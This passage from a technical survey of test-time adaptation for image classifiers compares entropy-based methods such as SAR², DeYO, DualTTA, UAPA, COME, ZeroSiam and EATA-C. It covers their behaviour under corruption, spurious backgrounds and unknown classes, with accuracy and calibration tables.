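Computing the two terms directly from each batch would work poorly on the streams SAR is meant for. In a class-ordered stream, almost all the images in a batch may show the same class, and their features shouldn't be pushed apart. With one image per batch, correlations across images are undefined. SAR² therefore stores one center per class, the average feature of the images it assigns to that class. When a class appears in a batch, its new center is 0.9 times the batch's center plus 0.1 times the old one. SAR² begins updating the model once it has centers for 100 classes. It computes both terms from the centers, so each predicted class counts once, however many images the model assigns to it. This limits the influence of over-predicted classes, much as DSBR's weights do.

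The inequity term also avoids a side effect of an older remedy, which pushes the average of a batch's predictions toward equal shares for all classes. A batch of 64 confident predictions can cover at most 64 of 1,000 classes, so equal shares are possible only if the individual predictions become less confident. The inequity term constrains only the prediction for the average feature, so individual predictions can stay confident. When each term was added to Tent on the ResNet and tested on shuffled streams at severity 5, the older term gave 38.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 20.2 points, while the inequity term gave 48.9% and 7.5 points. The calibration error was 48.7 points for Tent alone and 8.4 points for the unadapted model.

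Reducing redundancy improved accuracy even without entropy minimization. On shuffled streams at severity 5, it raised the group-normalized ResNet's accuracy from 30.6% to 49.1%, while Tent lowered it to 25.1%. With batch normalization, it added only 1.4 points, while Tent added 11.1. Adaptation seems able to provide much of its benefit without making individual predictions more confident, at least for networks that cannot re-estimate batch statistics.

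The full method was more accurate than SAR on every type of stream:

| Stream | ResNet-50, no adaptation | ResNet-50, SAR | ResNet-50, SAR² | Transformer, no adaptation | Transformer, SAR | Transformer, SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class order | 30.6% | 37.2% | 51.7% | 29.9% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| One image per batch | 30.6% | 34.5% | 53.8% | 29.9% | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 30.6% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 29.9% | 57.1% | 61.2% |
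| Corruptions in sequence, class order | 30.6% | 27.4% | 49.3% | 29.9% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet-R, class order | 40.8% | 42.9% | 48.4% | 43.1% | 52.0% | 56.2% |

When test images arrived in class order, SAR² removed the ResNet's two worst failures, raising accuracy to 56.1% on snow and 54.0% on elastic distortion. Accuracy on every corruption was at least as high as without adaptation, and the reset never triggered. Averaged over the first three streams, the transformer's accuracy rose from 57.1% with SAR to 61.1% with the inequity term added, 62.8% with the redundancy term added and 64.4% with both.

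SAR² also uses learning rates four to five times as high as SAR's, so some of its gain may come from larger steps that SAR could not take safely. It took 226 seconds to process 50,000 images, about twice as long as SAR, because it uses every image for the feature terms. A faster version that also filters images for these terms took 163 seconds and scored 0.4 points lower on the mixed stream. In tests by Nielen and colleagues, DSBR nearly matched the accuracy of SAR² on that stream with a simpler change to the loss.

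Some weaknesses remain. When the corruptions came in sequence, the ResNet's accuracy on altered brightness was 69.1%, no better than without adaptation. On defocus blur it was 29.8%, compared with 35.5% when the model started afresh. Both terms also ignore which label belongs to which cluster. If the model called every heron a crane and every crane a heron, the two stored centers would swap, but their average and the correlations between features would stay the same. Neither term would therefore push the model to correct the labels. The same applies to a model that confidently classifies birds by a changed background.

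## When the most confident predictions are the wrong ones

Under corruption, low-entropy predictions are less accurate than on clean images but usually still more accurate than high-entropy ones. Semantic shift can reverse this order. A misleading background can make a model most confident on the images it most often gets wrong, and every confident prediction on an image of an unknown class is wrong. New styles of depiction are less harmful, and entropy minimization often improves accuracy on them.

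### A background that outweighs the bird

To represent the Waterbirds dataset, the toy model needs a second feature, the background. Let x measure the bird's shape, with waterbirds scattered around +1 and landbirds around −1, so shape alone gives "waterbird" a logit of 2x. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which adds ln 19, or about 3, to the logit. A land background subtracts the same amount. A model that has learned both features has a logit of 2x + 3 on water and 2x − 3 on land. It is right 96% of the time in training, compared with 84% for a model that uses only shape.

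In the test set, half of the birds of each type are on the wrong background. For waterbirds on land, x is still centered on 1, but the logit is now 2x − 3, so the model is right only when x exceeds 1.5. That happens 31% of the time. The more confident the model is about these birds, the less often it is right:

| Absolute logit | Confidence | Accuracy, waterbirds on land | Accuracy, whole test set |
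|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 73% | 44% | 46% |
| 1 to 3 | 73% to 95% | 28% | 44% |
| Above 3 | Above 95% | 13% | 84% |

The model is confident and right about a waterbird on land only when the bird's shape is extremely typical, but a slightly atypical shape is enough to make it confident and wrong. Across the whole test set, the most confident predictions are still the most accurate, because most of them are for birds on matching backgrounds. Checking accuracy by entropy interval on the pooled data would therefore miss the reversal.

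For waterbirds on land, filtering by entropy makes the selected predictions less accurate. With two classes, EATA keeps predictions with entropy below 0.28 nats, which corresponds to an absolute logit above about 2.45. Only 15% of the predictions that pass this filter for waterbirds on land are correct.

Suppose that adaptation can change only the weight of the background, which starts at 3. Entropy falls as logits move away from zero. Most logits already have the sign that the background favors, both for birds on matching backgrounds and for birds on the wrong ones, so minimizing entropy on either group raises the weight. When the weight reaches 4, accuracy has dropped from 31% to 16% on birds with the wrong background and risen from 99.4% to 99.9% on the others.

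### Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports the same reversal in a trained ResNet-50. The network did worst on one combination of bird and background, and among those images it was least accurate on the quarter with the lowest entropy. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image influenced predictions made with 100% confidence. The correct predictions relied mainly on the bird, and the wrong ones more on the background.

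The area under the risk-coverage curve shows how badly entropy ranks these predictions. If entropy were unrelated to correctness, the area would be close to the error rate, which is 35% in this group before adaptation. A perfect ranking would give about 7%. Entropy gave 56%, so accepting predictions at random would have worked better than accepting the most confident ones.

ColoredMNIST is a harsher test. The model has to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and each digit is red or green. Color agrees with the class for 80% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, so a model that used only color would be wrong nine times out of ten. The table gives average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst combination of class and background (or color):

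| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| SAR | 82.6% | 53.4% | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 67.4% |

On Waterbirds, Tent barely changed average accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group fell by 11 points. The entropy filters in EATA and SAR did not prevent this loss. DeYO, the paper's proposed method, was the only one that improved worst-group accuracy on either dataset.

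Both networks use batch normalization, and the comparison doesn't include a method that only re-estimates the normalization statistics. Some of the damage attributed to entropy minimization could therefore come from the new statistics. DeYO and the other methods all use new statistics, so the gap between them is better evidence about the choice of images.

### How a confident image does harm

The linear classifier from the section on gradients explains part of this. A step on an image with features v and predicted class ŷ narrows the gap between the two classes' average logits if ŷv·d is negative, where d is the difference between the classes' average features in the test data. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* applies this condition to features that correlate with the label in both training and test data, such as shape, and to features that correlate with it only in training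 data, such as background or color.

For a confident prediction of class +1, the shape features add a positive amount to ŷv·d, while the training-only features add a negative amount or nothing. If the negative amount is larger than the positive one, the image is harmful. Entropy depends only on the total logit, so two images can have equal entropy when one image's logit comes from shape and the other's from color.

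In ColoredMNIST, let class +1 be the digits 5 to 9, which are mostly red in training. In the test data, 10% of them are red, compared with 90% of the lower digits, so the entry of d for redness is −0.8. Suppose a shape feature averages 0.7 in class +1 and 0.3 in the other class, so its entry is 0.4. A red digit with a shape value of 1, classified as +1, then has ŷv·d = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The image is harmful even if it shows a 7 and the prediction is right, because the step also strengthens the link between redness and class +1, so removing every wrong prediction would still leave some harmful images.

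The condition fits Waterbirds less well because each type of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds. The background's entry in d is therefore zero, and the condition flags no image because of its background. The background's effects also cancel on average in the toy model, so the average logit is +2 for waterbirds and −2 for landbirds whatever the background's weight. As that weight grows, the gap between the averages stays the same while accuracy collapses on birds whose background misleads the model.

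The proof also assumes two classes and a linear classifier with fixed features. Tent adjusts scale and shift parameters inside a deep network, which changes the features. The proposition therefore suggests a mechanism for real networks, but experiments are needed to show that it matters.

### DeYO: shuffling the image

DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", tests whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. For each image:

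1. The model makes its prediction. DeYO skips the image if the entropy exceeds 0.5 ln C, a slightly looser threshold than EATA's.
2. DeYO cuts the image into a 4 × 4 grid, shuffles the patches and classifies the result. Shuffling breaks up the outline of the object but preserves most colors and textures.
3. It computes how much probability the originally predicted class has lost, and skips the image if the drop is too small. The cutoff is 0.2 or 0.3 on ImageNet-C and 0.5 on the two-class datasets.
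4. It multiplies the entropy of each remaining image by exp(0.4 ln C − H) + exp(drop) and takes a gradient step.

If the probability of "waterbird" falls from 95% to 30% after shuffling, the drop is 0.65 and the image passes. If it falls only to 90%, the prediction probably depends on something that shuffling preserves, such as the texture of water, and DeYO skips the image. With two classes, the probability can drop by more than 0.5 only if the predicted class changes.

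The extra classification takes little compute because it needs no gradient. DeYO took 114 seconds for 50,000 images, compared with 86 for Tent and 123 for SAR.

On Waterbirds, nearly all the benefit of filtering comes from the shuffling test. In an ablation, Tent alone reached 55.3% worst-group accuracy. Adding only the entropy filter gave 54.9%, while adding only the shuffling test gave 66.6%. The best version, at 76.0%, used the shuffling test and both weights but no entropy filter. Adding the filter lowered accuracy to 73.1%. The ColoredMNIST experiments omitted the entropy filter.

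Covering the center of the image instead of shuffling it ranked the worst group's predictions slightly better, probably because the birds in Waterbirds are in the center. Covering the center would work less well for objects near the edge.

### DeYO on corrupted images

DeYO also works on ordinary corruption, but its advantage there is smaller. With a batch-normalized ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, its average accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 47.8% for EATA and 43.1% for Tent. The gap was wider when images arrived in class order. DeYO reached 43.9% on a group-normalized ResNet-50, where SAR reached 36.3%, and 62.3% on a vision transformer, where SAR reached 54.8%.

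Those class-order averages include some very unstable results. The last column gives the mean over repeated runs and the spread between them:

| Network and corruption | No adaptation | SAR | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fog | 33.6% | 34.9% | 39.7% ± 27.4 |
| ResNet-50, zoom blur | 24.9% | 29.8% | 13.2% ± 9.8 |
| Transformer, shot noise | 6.7% | 34.9% | 36.0% ± 25.2 |
| Transformer, zoom blur | 27.1% | 53.1% | 46.2% ± 18.7 |

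A spread of 27 points around a mean of 40% suggests that some runs worked well and others collapsed. The spread was below one point on most other corruptions, and on all of them at severity 3. A test for shape does not address the feedback loop that leads to collapse. If a model labels every foggy image "geyser" because of a vague outline, shuffling the image may well lower the probability of "geyser", so the image would pass the test.

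The images that pass both tests are also far from reliable under heavy noise. The researchers sorted 50,000 images with severity-5 Gaussian noise by the two criteria and measured the accuracy of the model before adaptation:

| Images | Share of all images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fail both tests | 84.2% | 9.9% |
| Pass exactly one test | 5.9% | 34% |
| Pass both tests | 9.9% | 49.1% |

The model was wrong on about half of the images that DeYO treats as most reliable. It was right on about 46% of the images that the entropy filter alone would have selected, so the shuffling test added only three percentage points. Adaptation still raised accuracy on this corruption to 35.6%, the best result of any method in the comparison. It did not need mostly correct pseudo-labels here, as Press and colleagues also found when they removed the correctly classified images.

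### When shape is the wrong cue

DeYO assumes that shape is the feature that still predicts the label under shift. This is reasonable for birds and digits, but some classes are easier to recognize by local detail, such as the weave of a fabric or the pattern of an animal's coat. When a correct prediction is based on such detail, its probability barely drops after shuffling, so DeYO discards a useful image. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* acknowledges this limitation. Shuffling also breaks up large structures in the background, such as a shoreline, so a drop in probability does not prove that the model relied on the object.

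Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar objection for data in which the style changes, and propose a second test. Their method, DualTTA, randomly alters the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early layer of the network. This imitates a change of color, contrast or texture and leaves the content in place. DualTTA then sorts the images by how the predicted class responds:

- The image is probably classified correctly if shuffling lowers the probability of the predicted class by more than 0.4 and the change of style lowers it by less than 0.7.
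- It is suspect if shuffling lowers the probability by less than 0.4 and the change of style lowers it by more than 0.7.
- DualTTA ignores all other images.

It minimizes entropy on the first group and maximizes it, at half the weight, on the suspect images. Raising the entropy of a confident mistake weakens the features that led to the mistake, though it does not identify the right class. If the suspect prediction was right, the same step weakens useful features.

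Nguyen and colleagues tested this on ColoredMNIST, on PACS and on Office-Home, which has art, clip art, product images and ordinary photographs. On PACS and Office-Home, they trained the model on one style and tested it on the other three. The figures are average accuracies:

| Method | ColoredMNIST | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5% | 72.3% | 59.1% |
| Tent | 56.5% | 75.0% | 61.1% |
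| EATA | 60.7% | 72.5% | 52.3% |
| DeYO | 78.0% | 75.2% | 59.1% |
| DualTTA, ignoring suspect images | 80.7% | 75.5% | 61.1% |
| DualTTA | 82.1% | 76.0% | 61.5% |

DualTTA's worst-group accuracy on ColoredMNIST was 68.8%, compared with 65.6% for DeYO in the same tests. The two were nearly equal on Waterbirds (72.5% and 72.0%). Most of DualTTA's lead over DeYO comes from choosing different images for entropy minimization. Raising entropy on suspect images added between 0.4 and 1.5 points.

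The ablations suggest that each test suits a different shift. On ColoredMNIST, removing the shuffling test lowered performance by 7.5 points, while removing the style test lowered it by 3. On PACS, the drops were 0.2 points without the shuffling test and 1.5 without the style test. Someone choosing between the tests would need to know in advance which features the shift has made unreliable.

It is also unclear how well DualTTA identifies mistakes. On images with impulse noise, 71% of the predictions it classed as reliable were right, and 82% of those it classed as unreliable were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues do not give the severity of the noise. At severity 5, an unadapted ResNet-50 with group normalization is wrong on 78% of such images, so if they used that severity, the predictions classed as unreliable were hardly worse than a random selection.

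DualTTA doesn't prevent every failure on corrupted images either. On the group-normalized ResNet-50 at severity 5, its accuracy averaged 41.8%, below EATA's 45.4%. On fog, its accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 34.0% for the unadapted model.

### New styles of depiction

On PACS and Office-Home, plain Tent outperformed the unadapted model even though the test images were in styles absent from training. Results on larger datasets confirm that a change of style alone does not make entropy minimization fail.

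On ImageNet-R, Tent lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 57.7%, and EATA's filters lowered it to 54.5%. New statistics alone lowered it to 59.7%, about two thirds of Tent's gain. With EATA's filters, however, the gradient steps contributed more than the statistics did. Rusak and colleagues also used entropy minimization on a much stronger model, EfficientNet-L2, and lowered its ImageNet-R error from 23.5% to 19.7%.

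Networks that cannot re-estimate batch statistics also gained. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports these accuracies on ImageNet-R with the images in class order:

| Network | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | SAR | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 40.8% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 42.5% | 47.0% |
| Vision transformer | 43.1% | 49.9% | 51.0% | 51.7% | 59.3% |

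The entropy filters in EATA and SAR made little difference, while DeYO's shuffling test helped considerably. Drawings and sculptures usually keep an object's shape but lose its natural color and texture, so shape is a sensible cue here. Shuffling contributed little in the PACS ablation, but DualTTA's style test was still active there and may have excluded many of the same images.

ImageNet-R pools its styles, so its averages could hide failures on some of them. ImageNet-D keeps them separate. The adapted accuracies given earlier for this dataset came from Rusak and colleagues' robust pseudo-labeling. Their detailed results also cover entropy minimization and, for the ResNet-50, new statistics alone:

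| Style | ResNet-50, source | ResNet-50, new statistics | ResNet-50, entropy minimization | EfficientNet-L2, source | EfficientNet-L2, entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 59.9% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
| Paintings | 34.9% | 36.5% | 40.8% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| Clip art | 24.0% | 29.8% | 34.9% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| Sketches | 18.0% | 21.7% | 24.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
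| Infographics | 10.4% | 11.8% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 8.7% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

For the ResNet-50, the gradient steps added 2.4 to 5.1 points over new statistics alone in every style except quick drawings. On real photographs, this gain more than offset a small loss from the new statistics. EfficientNet-L2 lost accuracy on infographics and quick drawings, as it did with robust pseudo-labeling.

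ImageNet-D maps 463 ImageNet classes to 164 broad classes, so a prediction for a picture of a bird counts as correct if it names any of 39 bird species. Adaptation could therefore make the model confuse bird species more often without affecting these figures.

The ResNet-50's errors differ between the two hardest styles, infographics and quick drawings. Its most common prediction for infographics, "website", is not one of the dataset's classes. About 75% of its predictions on infographics and 76% on quick drawings fell outside those classes. Among the remaining predictions, 41% were correct on infographics but only 3% on quick drawings. The network thus recognizes many objects in infographics when it does not respond to the page layout, but almost nothing in quick drawings. Adaptation may therefore have had enough correct predictions to start from on infographics but not on quick drawings.

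Rusak and colleagues did not report the entropy of the "website" and "comic book" predictions, so it is unknown whether these errors are more confident than the correct answers, as in Waterbirds, or less confident.

### Unknown classes

Unlike an image of a known class in a new style, an image of an unknown class has no correct label among the classifier's options, but entropy minimization still pushes the model toward one of them. Suppose a classifier for herons, cranes and storks receives a picture of a garbage truck and assigns the three classes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A small gradient step to reduce the entropy raises the logit for "heron" and lowers the other two. Entropy can reach zero only if a single known class has all the probability, so driving it toward zero moves the prediction toward a false label.

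*OVANet* (2021) attributes this to the form of the network's output, so it uses a separate classifier for each known class, which decides between "this class" and "not this class". If the heron classifier gives the truck a 90% probability of not being a heron, minimizing its entropy strengthens that correct answer. The network can then confidently classify the truck as unknown. An ordinary softmax classifier has no "not this class" output, and test-time adaptation usually has to work with the classifier it is given.

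Unknown objects can also harm predictions for known ones, because all images share the updated parameters. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, describe a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. It learned its classes from one dataset and then adapted to another, which contains guardrails and a garbage truck that the first dataset did not label. The researchers treat updates from these pixels as noise, like updates from ordinary mistakes, and warn that performance degrades significantly over long adaptation.

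*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* measured both effects. Its test streams combine severity-5 images from CIFAR-10-C or CIFAR-100-C with photographs of house numbers that have the same corruptions. No house number belongs to a known class. The table gives accuracy on the known classes and the AUROC for telling known images from unknown ones, in percent, so that 50 is chance:

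| Method | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, accuracy | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9 | 53.3% | 60.6 |
| New statistics only | 84.2% | 80.4 | 57.2% | 72.5 |
| Tent | 79.1% | 67.8 | 50.2% | 59.4 |
| EATA | 76.2% | 55.4 | 61.3% | 87.1 |
| SAR | 78.4% | 66.2 | 59.7% | 71.7 |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 92.2 | 59.0% | 88.1 |
| UAPA | 84.5% | 96.2 | 60.1% | 93.3 |

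Tent's entropy steps lowered accuracy by five points on CIFAR-10-C and seven on CIFAR-100-C, compared with updating the normalization statistics alone. They also made unknown images much harder to detect. At a cutoff that accepts 95% of the known images in CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted model wrongly accepts 79% of the unknown ones, and Tent accepts 96%. EATA, which filters images by entropy, was the worst method on CIFAR-10-C but had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, so an entropy filter cannot reliably keep unknown objects out.

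*Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) describes the problem in terms of the difference in entropy between known and unknown inputs. A larger difference makes unknown inputs easier to detect, but Tent does not increase the difference because it lowers entropy on both kinds of input. UniEnt, the method from *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, is meant to widen the difference by raising entropy on suspected unknowns. Its loss also rewards varied predictions across the batch, which discourages collapse.

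UAPA, the method of *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, also raises entropy on suspected unknowns but identifies them differently. It combines two scores:

- The distance score is low if the image's features, computed by a frozen copy of the source model, point in nearly the same direction as the classifier weights of some known class.
- The evidence score depends on the size of the logits, which the softmax function discards. The logits (6, 1, 1) and (2, −3, −3) both give the first class a probability of 98.7%, so their entropy is identical. UAPA's uncertainty, before it rescales the values within the batch, is 0.26 for the first and 0.57 for the second.

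The evidence score can therefore flag an image that an entropy threshold would accept. The paper notes that the score is not a calibrated probability. Rescaling also makes it relative to the batch, so the most uncertain image gets a score close to 1 even if every image in the batch shows a known class.

On CIFAR-10-C, UAPA's benefit is almost entirely in detecting unknown images. It accepts only 14% of them at the same cutoff, but its accuracy on the known classes is just 0.3 points higher than with new statistics alone. The unknown images are house numbers, which are relatively easy to separate because they look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

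The results are much weaker on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where the unknown images show objects from outside the ImageNet classes. With a ResNet-50, new statistics alone gave an accuracy of 33.8% and an AUROC of 56.4. Tent lowered accuracy to 25.5% and AUROC to 52.2. UAPA reached an accuracy of 33.9% and an AUROC of 67.5, but still accepted 81% of the unknown images. With a vision transformer, UAPA's AUROC was 52.9, barely above chance, and UniEnt's was 46.9. Treating known and unknown images differently helps little when a method raises entropy on known images and lowers it on unknown ones.

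## Changing the objective, resetting the model and choosing settings without labels

EATA, SAR and DeYO exclude some images from the update but still minimize entropy on the rest, so a collapsed model still has the lowest possible loss. Some newer methods change the loss so that more confidence is not always better. Others are built on the assumption that adaptation will eventually go wrong, and they restore the source model to keep the damage from lasting. Both approaches require choosing settings, such as a learning rate or a reset interval, without labels.

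### Leaving room for uncertainty

A softmax classifier has to divide all its probability among the known classes, even when it has little evidence for any of them. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *COME*, give it a way to express that it doesn't know, without retraining the network. COME (Conservatively Minimizing Entropy) treats the logits as evidence and uses them to define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all possible lists of class probabilities. The distribution has one parameter for each class:

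α_k = e^(max(z_k, 0))

The larger the sum S of these parameters, the more evidence there is. With K classes, COME converts them into a belief for each class and a single uncertainty:

b_k = (α_k − 1) / S and u = K / S

COME's beliefs and uncertainty add up to one. For the logits (1, 0, 0), softmax gives the top class 58%, but COME gives it a belief of 36% and leaves 64% for uncertainty. For (5, 0, 0), the belief rises to 98% and the uncertainty falls to 2%.

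COME minimizes the entropy of the beliefs and the uncertainty together, so an image with little evidence can reach low entropy by moving toward "don't know". This option has little effect on its own, because a trained network usually starts with far more belief in one class than uncertainty. COME therefore also tries to keep each image's uncertainty close to its value in the source model. In practice, it treats the length of the logit vector as fixed when it computes the gradient. A step can then lower entropy by changing the relative sizes of the logits, but not by scaling them all up. In the toy model, that scaling lowered entropy without improving accuracy.

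This limits confidence. If an image's uncertainty was u₀ in the source model and changes by at most δ, no class can have a belief above 1 − u₀ + δ. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the softmax probability of the top class:

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−K/(u₀ − δ)))

This limit has no practical effect with a thousand classes. Uncertainty can't exceed one, so the exponent is −1,000 or lower and the limit is indistinguishable from 100% for every image. The code also fixes the length of the current logits rather than the source model's, so uncertainty can still drift over many steps. The support for COME is therefore mainly experimental.

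Zhang and colleagues replaced the entropy loss in existing methods with COME and tested them on ImageNet-C at severity 5. They used a vision transformer with an unadapted accuracy of 39.8%. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy was:

| Method | Reset for each corruption, entropy | Reset for each corruption, COME | In sequence, entropy | In sequence, COME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 52.6% | 61.2% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
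| EATA | 62.1% | 64.4% | 65.2% | 66.3% |
| SAR | 54.2% | 64.2% | 30.4% | 65.1% |

Much of COME's benefit comes from preventing collapse. Almost two thirds of Tent's gain from COME comes from snow and frost, on which Tent alone fell to 10.5% and 26.4%. In the sequence, SAR stayed above 50% for eight corruptions and then dropped to 3% or less on the last six, but it remained stable with COME.

In an open-world test, half of the images in the stream showed unknown objects. The false positive rate measures how often confidence fails to separate correct predictions from errors and unknown objects. Averaged over five sets of unknown images, Tent raised this rate from 66.9% to 69.3%, while Tent with COME lowered it to 61.0%. Accuracy on known classes was 68.1% with Tent and 70.6% with COME. Even at a false positive rate of 61.0%, confidence is still a poor detector of unknown objects.

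The ablation shows that the fixed logit length matters more than the Dirichlet distribution:

| Loss | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 52.8% | 10.6% |
| Entropy with beliefs and uncertainty | 52.7% | 10.4% |
| Entropy with fixed logit length | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| COME (both) | 61.2% | 51.7% |

Adding the uncertainty term to the fixed length greatly improved accuracy on the worst corruption but hardly changed the average, so it must have lowered accuracy by roughly 1.5 points on each of the others.

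Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that COME may work less well if the source model is already overconfident, since it preserves that model's uncertainty. Its performance also depends on the network. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested COME combined with DeYO on a mixed stream of all 15 corruptions. The combination lowered the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt from 34.7% to 23.7% and of a small Swin transformer from 31.3% to 19.1%.

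### Two shortcuts and an asymmetric network

Chen, Niu and colleagues identify two shortcuts that lower entropy without improving predictions. A model can make all its logits larger, or it can push the logits of every image toward the same class. When they ran Tent on images with severe snow, both happened as accuracy fell. COME fixes the length of the logit vector, which directly affects only the first shortcut.

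ZeroSiam borrows an idea from self-supervised learning, where networks learn from unlabeled images by making two views of an image produce similar outputs. A network could satisfy that goal by giving every image the same output. Some methods avoid this by processing the two views differently, and ZeroSiam creates a similar asymmetry within a single pass through the network:

1. The network computes an image's features and classifies them as usual. This is the target prediction q, which the user receives.
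2. A small linear layer, the predictor, transforms the same features, and the same classifier turns them into the online prediction p. The predictor starts out leaving the features unchanged, so p and q are equal at first.
3. ZeroSiam minimizes the entropy of p plus a penalty for the difference between p and q. It treats q as a constant when computing the gradient.
4. The step updates the predictor and the normalization layers' scales and shifts.

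The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. When the entropy and the penalty have equal weight, as in the main experiments, they combine into

−Σ p_k ln q_k − Σ q_k ln p_k − H(q)

where H(q) is constant within a step. At the start, p equals q, and the gradient of the first sum for logit k is −p_k(ln p_k + H), exactly as in plain entropy minimization. The gradient of the second sum is p_k − q_k, which is zero. ZeroSiam thus begins by pushing the logits as Tent would. Once the predictor changes, p_k − q_k is no longer zero and pulls the online prediction back toward the target.

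A single linear layer can easily learn to enlarge all features or shift them toward one class. According to Chen, Niu and colleagues, the predictor therefore absorbs these shortcuts, which separates the two predictions and increases the penalty. Their measurements fit this account, since the predictor moved further from its starting point on streams with more uneven classes, and the logits stopped growing under ZeroSiam but kept growing under Tent.

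The loss alone does not rule out collapsed solutions as minima, although Chen, Niu and colleagues write that this design does. If both predictions assign 100% probability to the same class for every image, the entropy and the penalty are both zero, which is the lowest value the loss can have. ZeroSiam seems instead to make collapse harder to reach through gradient steps. Even a fixed, slightly random predictor raised a vision transformer's accuracy on class-ordered streams to 60.7%, compared with 47.3% for Tent and 64.1% for the learned predictor.

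The main tests used five networks without batch normalization, including three small ones that collapse easily. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 was:

| Adaptation images | No adaptation | Tent | SAR | EATA | DeYO | DeYO with COME | ZeroSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, one corruption at a time | 29.0% | 33.5% | 38.0% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 50.1% |
| Class order | 29.0% | 30.9% | 38.8% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 42.5% | 52.9% |
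| All corruptions mixed | 29.9% | 14.3% | 39.5% | 42.9% | 38.1% | 34.4% | 44.2% |
| Misclassified images only, one at a time | 29.0% | 21.7% | 33.8% | 33.5% | 29.8% | 33.6% | 52.0% |

ZeroSiam had the highest average in every row, though not on every network. On the mixed stream, EATA beat it by two points on the Swin transformer, and DeYO beat it by two points on the larger vision transformer. ZeroSiam and Tent each took 193 seconds to process 50,000 images, while SAR took 382.

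The last row resembles the exclusion experiment in *The Entropy Enigma*, in which Tent kept 85% of its gain without the images the model had classified correctly. Here, Tent made the models less accurate. The two experiments differ in more than their starting predictions, because here the corruption was more severe, the networks could not re-estimate batch statistics, and images arrived one at a time. ZeroSiam reached almost the same accuracy as with all the images (52.5%), which shows that useful updates were still possible.

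ZeroSiam has no information about which label is correct. If a water background makes both branches classify a landbird as a waterbird, the penalty is small and the error remains. All the reported image experiments use ImageNet-C, so they do not test this case.

### Agreement between networks

EATA-C, the extension of EATA by Tan and colleagues, targets the overconfidence that EATA's entropy loss produces. It keeps EATA's two filters and its Fisher penalty but replaces the weighted entropy loss with a comparison between two versions of the network. The full network classifies each image, then a sub-network that randomly skips some layers classifies the images that pass the filters. If ŷ is the full network's prediction and ŷ_sub the sub-network's, EATA-C trains the sub-network to match

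(ŷ + (1 − p) · ŷ_sub) / (2 − p)

where p is a constant between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, the full network's prediction makes up two thirds of this target. The gradient changes only the sub-network's output, but the two networks share their parameters, so the update affects the full network too. This consistency loss rewards agreement and does not by itself require confidence.

EATA-C then adds an entropy term whose sign depends on the image. If both networks rank the same class first, the term lowers the sub-network's entropy. If they disagree, it raises that entropy, on the assumption that the image is ambiguous or too difficult. For example, if the full network labels an image "heron" and the sub-network labels it "crane", EATA-C makes the prediction less certain, whereas Tent would make it more certain.

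Tan and colleagues adapted models to the 15 corruptions in sequence at severity 5, without resets:

| Method | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, calibration error | Vision transformer, accuracy | Vision transformer, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9% | 12.6 | 39.8% | 7.5 |
| New statistics only | 33.7% | 2.7 | – | – |
| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3 | 62.6% | 14.6 |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7 | 66.7% | 5.1 |

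EATA-C removed more than half of EATA's calibration error and improved accuracy. On ImageNet-R, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.0% to 47.1%, but its calibration error was 13.3 points, almost the same as with new statistics alone (13.4). The model's confidence remained much too high on drawings and sculptures, even though more predictions were right.

Agreement can't reveal an error that both networks make. A sub-network relies on most of the same features as the full network, so a misleading background may lead both to the same wrong prediction, and EATA-C then lowers that prediction's entropy. The method also suits only networks that tolerate missing layers. Tan and colleagues used models whose original training had included random layer skipping.

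### Pulling features toward the classifier's weights

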